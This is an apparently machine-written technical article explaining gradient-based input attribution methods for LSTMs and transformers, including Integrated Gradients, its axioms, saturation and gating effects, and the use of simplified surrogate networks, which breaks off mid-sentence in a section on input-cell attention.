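# Gradient-based input attribution in sequence models, and what simplified networks show about ordinary ones

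## What are input attribution and surrogate networks?

Input attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. Each technique gives every part of an input (such as a word, pixel or time step) a number for its share in one output of the network. People use these numbers to check whether a classifier relies on relevant words or on accidents of its training data. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend attribution for triage, debugging and first audits, but consider it insufficient on its own for explaining how a network computes its answer.

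Many attribution methods use derivatives, which can be misleading in networks that process sequences. Researchers therefore study surrogates, simpler networks that stand in for an ordinary trained one because their correct attributions are easier to compute or already known.

### Sequence models

A sequence model takes an ordered series of items and produces one or more scores. In text, the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Because a network computes with numbers, its first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a vector learned in training. A classifier produces one score per class, and a language model produces one score for each possible next token. Below, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ stands for the embeddings of a text of $T$ tokens, and $F(x)$ for the single score being explained.

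A recurrent network works through the text one position at a time. At each step it combines the new embedding with a recurrent state, a vector that holds the result of the step before, so that the final state depends on the whole text. During training, error signals have to travel back through all these steps, and in a plain recurrent network they tend to vanish or blow up on the way. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with memory cells that counter the vanishing. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, write its standard form as six equations:

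$$z_t = g(W_z x_t + U_z y_{t-1} + b_z) \quad \text{(cell input)}$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i y_{t-1} + b_i) \quad \text{(input gate)}$$

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f y_{t-1} + b_f) \quad \text{(forget gate)}$$

$$c_t = i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} \quad \text{(cell state)}$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o y_{t-1} + b_o) \quad \text{(output gate)}$$

$$y_t = o_t \odot h(c_t) \quad \text{(cell output)}$$

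The $W$ matrices weight the current embedding, the $U$ matrices weight the cell output of the previous step, and the $b$ vectors are constants. The functions $g$ and $h$ are usually the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A gate therefore controls how much of what it multiplies gets through, from nothing at 0 to everything at 1. The cell input $z_t$ is the new content that can enter the cell. The input gate sets how much of it enters, the forget gate sets how much of the old cell state remains, and the output gate sets how much of the cell appears in the output $y_t$.

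If the input and forget gates both stay at 1, the cell state is a running sum, and the first word can count for as much as the last. If the forget gate stays at 0.9 instead, about 12 per cent of a stored value is left after twenty steps. The equations for the cell state and the cell output also multiply quantities that each depend on the text, and it is not obvious how to divide the credit for a product between its factors.

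The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes all positions in parallel. Barez and colleagues describe it as a running sum. Each position starts with its embedding, and each layer adds two terms to the vector there, one from an attention module and one from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. Each position computes a query, a key and a value, which are linear functions of its vector. A softmax turns the matches between a position's query and the keys into attention weights that sum to one, and these weights determine how much of each value the position receives. The MLP works on each position separately and has the form $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $h$ is the position's vector and $\sigma$ here is any nonlinear function. Normalisation steps rescale the vectors by a factor that depends on the vectors themselves.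 The transformer therefore also multiplies input-dependent quantities together, namely attention weights with values and vectors with scaling factors. If a researcher freezes the attention weights and scaling factors at their values for one particular text, only the MLPs remain nonlinear.

### Saliency, Gradient × Input and occlusion

Suppose a classifier of film reviews labels the sentence "I hate the movie" as negative. An attribution for that label consists of four numbers, and one would expect a large one for "hate" and small ones for the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, obtained roughly this picture from a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM (which processes the sentence in both directions). Their method was saliency. It starts from a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the network as if it were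 linear in the neighbourhood of the given text:

$$F(x) \approx \sum_t w_t \cdot x_t + b, \qquad w_t = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t}$$

Li and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative as the saliency of that dimension of the word's embedding. To get one number per word, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, square the derivatives and add them up: $\lVert \partial F / \partial x_t \rVert^2$. Either way, the result measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in the word's embedding, but because it has no sign, it doesn't show whether the word counts for or against the label. Some authors keep the sign. Hao (2020), for example, uses the plain derivative in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*.

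Gradient × Input multiplies the derivative by the embedding and sums over the dimensions:

$$R_t = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t} \cdot x_t = \sum_d x_{t,d}\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,d}}$$

This is the word's term in the linear approximation above. It can be positive or negative. Like saliency, it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, regardless of the text's length.

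Occlusion does without derivatives. It sets the embedding of one word to zero, runs the network again and records the difference:

$$R_t = F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_t = 0)$$

That takes a separate run for every word. A variant compares the predicted probabilities before and after in place of the raw scores.

Gradient × Input and occlusion agree exactly when the score is linear in a word's embedding, because deleting the word removes only its linear term. They can differ when the score is curved. In a toy network with a single input and the score $F(x) = x^2$, the score at $x = 2$ is 4. Occlusion also gives 4, because $F(0) = 0$. But the derivative is 4, so Gradient × Input gives $4 \times 2 = 8$, twice the score it is supposed to divide among the inputs. Integrated Gradients deals with curvature by averaging the derivative along a path from a reference input to the actual one, and layer-wise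 relevance propagation (LRP) replaces the derivative with fixed rules for dividing the output backwards, layer by layer.

### Faithfulness and the ablation test

Li and colleagues also tested the longer sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" on the plain recurrent network. Saliency was high for the second clause and low for the first. Yet the network classified the full sentence as very negative, and it classified the second clause alone as positive with high confidence. It must therefore have relied on "I hate the movie", despite that clause's low saliency. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives are a rough approximation that may not suffice in highly nonlinear cases.

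Such an attribution is unfaithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, so an explanation is judged against the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, contrasts what the model does with what a human would do given the same input. A heatmap that highlights "hate" looks sensible to a reader, but it is wrong if the network actually used the length of the review.

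Researchers can't directly look up what a large trained network relied on, so they mostly use an ablation test, in which they remove words in order of their attributions and measure how the prediction changes. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras and colleagues) applied this test to 1,849 film-review sentences of at least ten words. In sentences that the LSTM had classified correctly, it deleted up to three words, starting with the highest score for the true class. If the attribution method is good, accuracy should fall faster than it does under random deletion. In misclassified sentences, it deleted the lowest-scoring words first, which should raise accuracy because those words should be evidence against the true class. Squared saliency did worse than random deletion on the misclassified sentences. Its scores are never negative, so it gave the lowest scores to words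 that hardly mattered, and the misleading words were left in place.

The procedure has changed little for current language models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applies it to whole sentences of a prompt, overwriting them cumulatively from the highest attribution to the lowest and recording the probability of the output after each step. A smaller area under the resulting curve means a more faithful attribution.

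There are reasons not to take an ablation score as the last word. One is that occlusion has a built-in advantage, since it computes its scores by much the same operation as the test. Arras and colleagues accordingly treat occlusion as the brute-force yardstick for the other methods. A deeper difficulty is that "relied on" has more than one reading. Shanklin and colleagues discuss two common measures for a selected set of words $R$, where $s$ is the probability of the predicted class:

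$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(R \text{ alone})$$

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency both count as signs of a faithful explanation, but the two measures can disagree. Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 whenever a review contains "awful" or "dreadful", and a review contains both. The word "awful" then has a sufficiency of zero, which is excellent, because the probability is still 0.9 when the classifier sees only that word. Its comprehensiveness is also zero, which is poor, because removing the word leaves the probability unchanged. Shanklin and colleagues show that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and they argue that the choice of measure needs to be justified by how the explanation will be used.

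Deletion also produces broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in the score may reflect the unfamiliar input more than the word's importance. To address this, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions. The attribution must predict their effects within a tolerance, and the model's training must have covered inputs altered in the same way, such as texts with masked words. Most trained networks do not meet the second condition, so some doubt about their ablation results remains.

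### Kinds of surrogate

In machine learning generally, a surrogate is a simpler model, such as a decision tree or a rule list, trained to imitate a complex predictor. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) uses the word in this sense. In research on sequence models, surrogates are mostly neural networks themselves, and researchers build them in different ways.

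Some surrogate networks are simplified architectures that learn the task from data in place of the usual network. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues simplify the six LSTM equations. For example, they fix the forget gate at 1 and let the text enter only through the cell input. Their simplest version has no gates, and its cell state is $c_t = z_t + c_{t-1}$.

Other surrogates exist only to test attribution methods. An LSTM with a single memory cell and 17 trainable parameters can learn to add two numbers that appear somewhere in a longer sequence. The correct attribution is known, because each number contributes its own value to the sum. Hao instead sets all the weights by hand. One of his networks determines whether a string has more a's than b's. Its only cell adds a fixed amount for every a and subtracts the same amount for every b. When a heatmap for an ordinary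 trained classifier looks odd, nobody can tell whether the attribution method is wrong or the classifier relies on odd features. With Hao's networks, the fault must lie in the method, because we already know how the network uses its input.

Some simplified networks are modified copies of a trained network. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in nested strings. They then projected the queries and keys of one attention layer onto a few directions and left the other weights unchanged. Such a copy inherits most of its computation from the original, whereas a retrained surrogate only has to match the original's outputs. But a network that inherits parameters can still behave differently from the original. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (2026), a critique of an explanation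 method for image-and-text models, objects that the method reuses the original's parameters in an altered network without retraining, and that the two networks then perform very differently.

### Two meanings of transfer

Saying that a result "transfers" from a surrogate to an ordinary network can mean either that an attribution method that works on the surrogate also works on the ordinary network, or that an explanation of the surrogate, such as which words mattered, is also true of the ordinary network. A 17-parameter adding network is used to test the method, and its attributions aren't expected to describe a classifier of film reviews. When the surrogate is a simplified copy of an ordinary network, people hope the explanation will also be true of the original.

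An attribution method's failure on a simplified network is stronger evidence than its success. Arras and colleagues call success on their one-cell arithmetic task a "necessary (though not sufficient)" requirement. A method that assigns credit wrongly when the right answer is clear is hard to trust when it isn't, but a method that passes may still fail on a network with sixty cells and real sentences. Hao, however, holds the gates of his counting network open by giving the sigmoid an input of 50, where its derivative is practically zero. How much a failure under such conditions counts against a method depends on how close trained networks come to them.

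Matching outputs is a weak test of whether a surrogate explains the original network. When Friedman and colleagues reduced the queries and keys to four dimensions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly every time on bracket patterns that had occurred in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfect, while the simplified model deviated considerably. Another simplification, which puts all attention on the single best match, also differed from the original, slightly outperforming it on strings with deeper nesting.

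Two models can also give similar answers while relying on different parts of the input, so similar answers are not enough to show that the models share the same reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no reading questions. The median squared correlation between two models was 0.72 for their answers (measured as log-odds) and 0.45 for the effects of removing individual sentences. These were full-sized models and none was a simplification of another, so the figures do not measure how well a simplified copy would match its original.

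The problem of transfer disappears when the simplified network is the one in use, because the explanation is then of the system that makes the predictions. Arras and colleagues used their reduced LSTMs this way in a reinforcement-learning task. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* pursues the same idea for language models, with training that prepares the model for the interventions used to compute its attributions. The explanation may still be unfaithful, and the simplification may reduce accuracy. Arras and colleagues hold that in many cases a reduced LSTM solves the same problems about as well as a full one, but any loss of accuracy still has to be measured for each task.

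## How do Integrated Gradients divide a prediction among the inputs?

Integrated Gradients (IG) compares the text with a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "no information". The simplest baseline for a text sets every embedding to zero, although it is debatable whether a zero vector means "no word" to a network. IG moves in a straight line from the baseline to the text, averages the derivative along the way and multiplies this average by the distance travelled. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of input dimension $i$ as

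$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ is the fraction of the distance travelled along the line from the baseline to the input. With a zero baseline, every embedding has 30 per cent of its final size at $\alpha = 0.3$. A word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its embedding's dimensions.

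In the toy network $F(x) = x^2$ at $x = 2$, Gradient × Input gave 8 for an output of 4. The derivative rises evenly from 0 to 4 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, so its average is 2, and IG gives $2 \times 2 = 4$.

The formula predates its use on neural networks. Economists call it Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, after a 1974 book. In cost sharing, $F$ is the cost of a joint project, the inputs are the participants' demands, and the attributions are the amounts they pay.

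### Completeness

IG attributions always sum to the difference between the score of the text and the score of the baseline. To see why, write $\varphi(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the score at point $\alpha$ on the line. By the chain rule,

$$\varphi'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The right side becomes the sum of the IG attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes $\varphi(1) - \varphi(0)$. Therefore

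$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property, called completeness, means the attributions have the same units as the score. If a classifier gives a review a score of 2.1 and the baseline a score of 0.1, the attributions of the review's words sum to 2.0. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, because the attributions then sum to approximately the score itself.

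The derivation requires the partial derivatives to exist at almost every point of the line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$, whose partial derivatives don't exist where $x_1 = x_2$. The inputs are equal at every point of the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, so IG is undefined there even though the score rises from 0 to 1.

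### Saturation

With a baseline of 0, the function $f(x) = \tanh(5x)$ has an output of 0.9999 at $x = 1$, and its single input is responsible for all of it. But the curve is almost flat there, since its derivative, $5\,(1 - \tanh^2(5x))$, falls from 5 at the baseline to 0.0009 at the input. Gradient × Input therefore gives 0.0009, while IG gives $\tanh(5) - \tanh(0) = 0.9999$. About three quarters of the IG value comes from the first fifth of the line from the baseline to the input, where the curve is steep.

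The hyperbolic tangents and sigmoids of an LSTM flatten in the same way. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan looked for this effect in an LSTM language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English text. They gave the model the first ten words of each of 20 random passages and scaled all ten embeddings by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In all but one passage, the probability of the next word started near zero, varied at intermediate values of $\alpha$ and went flat as $\alpha$ approached 1. The derivative at the actual text was then close to zero, even though the words clearly affected the prediction.

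For the sentence beginning "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave the correct next word, "than", a probability of 0.5307. The attributions were:

| | the | shareholders | claimed | more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | −0.1814 | −0.1363 | 0.1890 | 0.6609 |
| Derivative | 0.0007 | −0.0021 | 0.0054 | −0.0009 |

The IG values sum to 0.5322, close to the probability, and "more" has by far the largest, although its derivative is slightly negative. The paper does not specify how each word's vector of derivatives was reduced to one number, so the signs and the ranking are safer to compare than the sizes. The flatness can't come from the final softmax alone, because a softmax responds most strongly to its inputs when the probability is near one half, as it is here. Some earlier part of the network must have saturated.

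In a second sentence, the token "ual" occurred twice. IG gave the first occurrence the highest attribution for the prediction of the second, while the derivatives were tiny and similar in size for several words. This example is weaker because the model gave the second "ual" a probability of only 0.0062.

Sundararajan and colleagues judged the IG results by whether they made sense, and they reported no ablation test on the language model. In their ablation test of an image classifier on 150 images, removing the pixels with the highest IG attributions lowered the score more than removing those with the largest derivatives. The language model example shows that saturation occurs in a trained LSTM and that IG can produce large attributions despite it, but it doesn't show whether those attributions divide the credit correctly among the words.

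### Computing the integral

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points on the line:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i')\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

Each point requires a forward and a backward pass, so IG takes $m$ times as much computation as Gradient × Input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5 per cent. They used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because the network was highly nonlinear. They advise checking whether the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ and increasing $m$ if they don't.

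The saturation example needs many steps, at least with this particular sum. For $\tanh(5x)$, ten steps give 0.750 and fifty give 0.950, against a true value of 0.9999. The sum begins at $k = 1$ and so leaves out the baseline itself, where the curve is steepest. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound for the closely related sum that begins at the baseline and leaves out the end. If $g(\alpha)$ is the quantity to integrate, the error is at most about

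$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_k |g'(\alpha_k)|\,(\alpha_{k+1} - \alpha_k)^2$$

The error is therefore largest where the gradient changes quickly, and the paper's algorithm chooses the points to make this bound small. With equal steps on $\tanh(5x)$, the bound is roughly $5/(2m)$, or 0.25 for ten steps and 0.05 for fifty, which matches the shortfalls above. A better rule can help more than extra steps. The trapezoid rule, which includes both ends of the line at half weight, already gives 0.9999 with ten intervals. Captum, a software library of attribution methods, uses 50 points by default under Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which spaces and weights the points for accuracy on smooth functions. According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients* documentation, it returns the completeness error only on request.

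*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this error equals the numerical error in the sum of the attributions. The sum can be right even when individual attributions are wrong, because their errors can cancel. For $\tanh(5x_1) - \tanh(5x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, ten steps give attributions of 0.750 and −0.750. Their sum is exactly right at 0, but each is off by a quarter.

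A stricter check compares each attribution with its value computed using many more steps. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) does this for an image classifier, whose output it divides among paths through the network. Each path's contribution at 64 steps differed from its 512-step value by less than 1% of a typical contribution.

For language models, no single number of steps suits every text. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) measured the completeness error at different step counts in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients* and recommended choosing the count separately for each input. In a companion paper in Japanese, *Integrated Gradientsにおける理想の積分ステップ数はインスタンス毎に異なる*, they found that the usual settings use more steps than necessary for over half of the inputs and too few for some. The count also varied in *XU-RS*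 (2026), which applied IG to a language model with 128 different baselines, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues found that experiments couldn't settle whether to average the gradient along a line or do something else. When an ablation test goes badly, the cause may be the unnatural input, the network or the attribution method. They therefore began with properties that any good method should have, which they called axioms.

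Sensitivity requires that if a text and a baseline differ in only one input and have different scores, that input receives a non-zero attribution. The counterexample for plain gradients uses the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ its derivative is zero, so both the derivative and Gradient × Input assign zero attribution to the only input, despite the rise.

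Sundararajan and colleagues treat sensitivity as a consequence of completeness, but this holds only for some methods. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that IG also needs the factor $(x_i - x_i')$, which gives zero to every input that equals its baseline. When only one input differs from its baseline, that input therefore receives the whole difference in the prediction. A rule that always assigned $F(x) - F(x')$ to the first word would also be complete, but it would give nothing to the second word even if that word alone were responsible for the score.

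Implementation invariance requires that two networks receive the same attributions if they compute the same function, even if their internal structure differs. Training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and it would be odd if the explanation changed with them. IG satisfies this axiom because it uses only derivatives of the function as a whole. Computing these derivatives layer by layer with the chain rule gives the same result whatever the network's internal structure.

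DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP, replaces the derivative at each nonlinear unit with the ratio of the unit's change in output to its change in input, both measured from the baseline. The chain rule doesn't hold for such ratios in general. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with these two networks:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

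The networks $f$ and $g$ compute the same function, because the expressions inside their outer ReLUs are equal when $x_1$ is at least 1, and both networks output 0 when $x_1$ is smaller, since neither expression is positive. At $(3, 1)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the output is 1. Along the line from the baseline, the output is 0 for the first half and then rises, with partial derivatives of 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. IG therefore gives $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ to $x_1$ and $1 \times (-0.5) = -0.5$ to $x_2$ for both networks. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$.

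Sundararajan and colleagues report the same failure for LRP, although whether it occurs depends on the LRP rule. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues prove in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that a basic version, ε-LRP, equals Gradient × Input when all nonlinearities are ReLUs. Among such networks, ε-LRP must therefore be invariant, as Gradient × Input is.

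Implementation invariance guarantees that a surrogate and the original network receive the same attributions only if their outputs are equal on all inputs, including the scaled embeddings between the baseline and the text, which correspond to no words. If their outputs are merely similar, their attributions may differ.

Three further axioms are simpler. If the function doesn't depend on an input, that input must get zero attribution. If a network's score is the sum of two other networks' scores, its attributions must be the sum of theirs (linearity). If swapping two inputs never changes the score, they must get equal attributions whenever they have equal values and equal baselines (symmetry).

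### Dividing a product

The simplest model of an LSTM gate is the product $f = x_1 x_2$. With the input $(2, 3)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, the output to divide is 6. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which rises from 0 to 3 along the line from the baseline to the input and averages 1.5. IG therefore gives $x_1$ an attribution of $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ averages 1, so $x_2$ also gets $3 \times 1 = 3$.

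Gradient × Input uses the derivatives at the actual input values and gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$. Occlusion also gives 6 and 6, since setting either factor to zero removes the whole output. With both methods, the attributions sum to 12, twice the output of 6.

Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion and IG are closely related. Like IG, occlusion of a single number gives a result equal to that number times an average derivative, but it varies only that input and keeps the others at their full values, whereas IG scales all inputs together. The two methods therefore agree when there is a single input and a zero baseline, so occlusion would have handled the $\tanh$ example just as well.

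Integrated Gradients (IG) and occlusion also give different results when either of two inputs would suffice, as in the review that contains both "awful" and "dreadful". A simple model is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, where 1 means that a word is present and 0 that it is absent. With both words present, the score is 1. Removing either word leaves the score unchanged, so occlusion gives each word 0. The derivatives at this point are also zero. IG gives each word one half, because the derivative with respect to each input falls steadily from 1 to 0 as both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, and its average is one half.

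IG is only one of many complete methods, because the derivation of completeness works for any smooth path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues call these path methods. For example, suppose $x_1$ moves first, from 0 to 2, while $x_2$ stays at 0. The product stays at 0, so none of it is attributed to $x_1$. Then $x_2$ moves from 0 to 3, the product rises to 6, and all 6 is attributed to $x_2$.

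| Method | $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, output 6 | $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| IG (straight line) | 3 and 3 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Path that moves $x_1$ first | 0 and 6 | 1 and 0 |
| Path that moves $x_2$ first | 6 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Gradient × Input | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
| Occlusion | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

Curved paths give intermediate attributions. For the product $x_1x_2$, the path $(2\alpha, 3\alpha^2)$, on which $x_2$ lags behind, attributes 2 to $x_1$ and 4 to $x_2$. Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions and the division depends on the path, so a completeness error of zero is not evidence that the division between a gate and its content is right.

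The double counting by Gradient × Input follows a general pattern. Suppose that multiplying all inputs by $\alpha$ multiplies the score by $\alpha^k$. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from a zero baseline to the input, the derivatives are $\alpha^{k-1}$ times their final values. The average of $\alpha^{k-1}$ along this line is $1/k$, so IG equals Gradient × Input divided by $k$. For $x^2$ and $x_1 x_2$, $k$ is 2. When $k = 1$, the two methods give the same result, and a single pass is enough. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) achieves $k = 1$ in many networks by removing the constant (bias) term from every layer. This doesn't work for an ordinary LSTM, because sigmoids and hyperbolic tangents don't scale in proportion to their inputs.

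DeepLIFT was designed to be complete, but it too fails on products. Ancona and colleagues give the example $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_2)$. At $(3, 2)$ the output is 4, and IG divides it into about 2.67 and 1.33. DeepLIFT, with the ordinary derivative for the multiplication, gives 4 and 4, which sum to 8. In their experiments, DeepLIFT failed to produce meaningful results on recurrent networks with gates.

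### Why a straight line?

Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims that do not hold as stated. They argued that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the zero rule for irrelevant inputs, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

The claim about path methods relied on a theorem from cost sharing, where costs never fall as demand rises and nobody pays a negative share, but a network's score can fall as well as rise. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that without those restrictions the axioms also allow paths that double back, which can give an input a negative attribution even if the function never decreases. They exclude such paths by adding an axiom that no attribution may be negative if no step from the baseline towards the input lowers the score. This leaves only methods that use a path that never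 doubles back, or that average over such paths.

*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) constructs a path other than the straight line that also preserves symmetry. This path is an artificial modification of the straight line and, according to the paper, no reason to abandon straight lines. There are also practical alternatives. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the network to reduce noise, and is complete and symmetry-preserving. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) follows causal relations among the inputs and is also complete.

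Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restore uniqueness among paths that never turn back by adding affine scale invariance, the requirement that changing an input's unit or zero point must not change its attribution. For example, symmetry alone doesn't apply to the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$ because the two values differ. Measuring $x_1$ in units of 2 and $x_2$ in units of 3 turns the function into $6 u_1 u_2$ at $(1, 1)$. The inputs are then interchangeable and have equal values, so by symmetry each must get 3.

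A method can also average over several paths, as the Shapley value does over every order in which the inputs could move one at a time. It also gives 3 and 3 for the product, but it disagrees with IG on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$. IG assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$ because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the line, while the Shapley value gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between these results is "somewhat subjective". Their practical objection to the Shapley value is the amount of computation it requires, since the number of orders grows as the factorial of the number of inputs.

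*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cautiously concludes that the uniqueness results strengthen the case for the straight line, since several sets of axioms lead to it, but that each result restricts in advance the kinds of method considered. For gates, symmetry is the premise open to dispute. One could argue that a gate deserves no credit in $x_1 x_2$ because it only lets the content through. That view conflicts with the axioms behind IG but is compatible with completeness.

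## What do recurrence and gates do to attributions?

An ordinary LSTM can weaken the signal from an early word at every later step, multiply signals by gates, and hold those gates so far open or shut that their derivatives almost vanish. These effects make it harder to divide a prediction among the words. Most methods designed for these problems date from 2017 to 2019, but newer gated sequence models, such as Mamba, have the same problems.

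### Decay over time

Substituting the cell-state equation, $c_t = i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$, into itself all the way back to an empty cell gives

$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k\Big) \odot i_t \odot z_t$$

Each step therefore adds what it wrote into the cell, multiplied by every later forget gate. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues use this structure to find the relevance of an input $\tau$ steps before the end. For a single cell with final relevance $R$, each unit of the final cell state is worth $R / c_T$, so

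$$R_{T-\tau} = \Big(\prod_{k=T-\tau+1}^{T} f_k\Big)\; i_{T-\tau}\, z_{T-\tau}\; \frac{R}{c_T}$$

Unless the forget gates stay at 1, their product shrinks roughly exponentially with distance. It can also drop suddenly. If the forget gate falls to 0.1 at the word "but", everything before it loses nine tenths of its share.

The derivation assumes that the cell input $z_t$ depends only on the current word. In a standard LSTM, both $z_t$ and the gates also depend on the previous output $y_{t-1}$. An early word can therefore affect the prediction by changing what later words write into the cell, and the formula omits this effect.

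A small attribution for an early word is a mistake only if the network still relied on that word.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue that saliency goes wrong in this way. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to an early input contains one factor for every later step:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_T} \Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial y_{k-1}}\Big) \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_t}$$

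They argue that the terms with recurrent weights die out if the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix is below 1, which reduces each factor to about $o_k (1 - \tanh^2 c_k) f_k$. This overstates the decay. The cell state passes from one step to the next without going through the output gate or the hyperbolic tangent, so each step along that route contributes only $f_k$. The output gate and the tanh derivative enter once, when the network reads out the cell at the end. They are still right that the forget gate controls how far saliency reaches.

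To test this, Ismail and colleagues generated series of 100 time steps, with 100 features at each step. The series were random noise, except for a block of features that they raised by 1 in one class and lowered by 1 in the other. They then compared each network's saliency map with the input using weighted Jaccard similarity, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Steps with the informative block | LSTM accuracy | LSTM similarity | Accuracy with input-cell attention | Similarity with input-cell attention |
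|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The row for steps 0–30 is no evidence against saliency. With two classes, an accuracy of 53.4% is close to guessing, so the LSTM had not learned to use the early block and a saliency map had little to show. The row for steps 30–70 is more informative, because the LSTM was nearly always right and only the middle of the series held any information. But the similarity depends on the size of the derivatives as well as their position, so a map that marked the right steps with tiny values would also score close to zero. The paper also measures each map's distance from an ideal map, which would be exactly 1 for a blank map. For the middle block, the distance was 1.003 for the LSTM and 0.891 for the network with input-cell attention, so input-cell attention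 helped but left the map far from ideal.

Input-cell attention changes what enters the LSTM cell. The cell normally receives only the current input $x_t$. In the modified network it receives a weighted mixture of all inputs so far, $M_t = A_t X_t$, where the rows of $X_t$ are the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_t$ and the weights are

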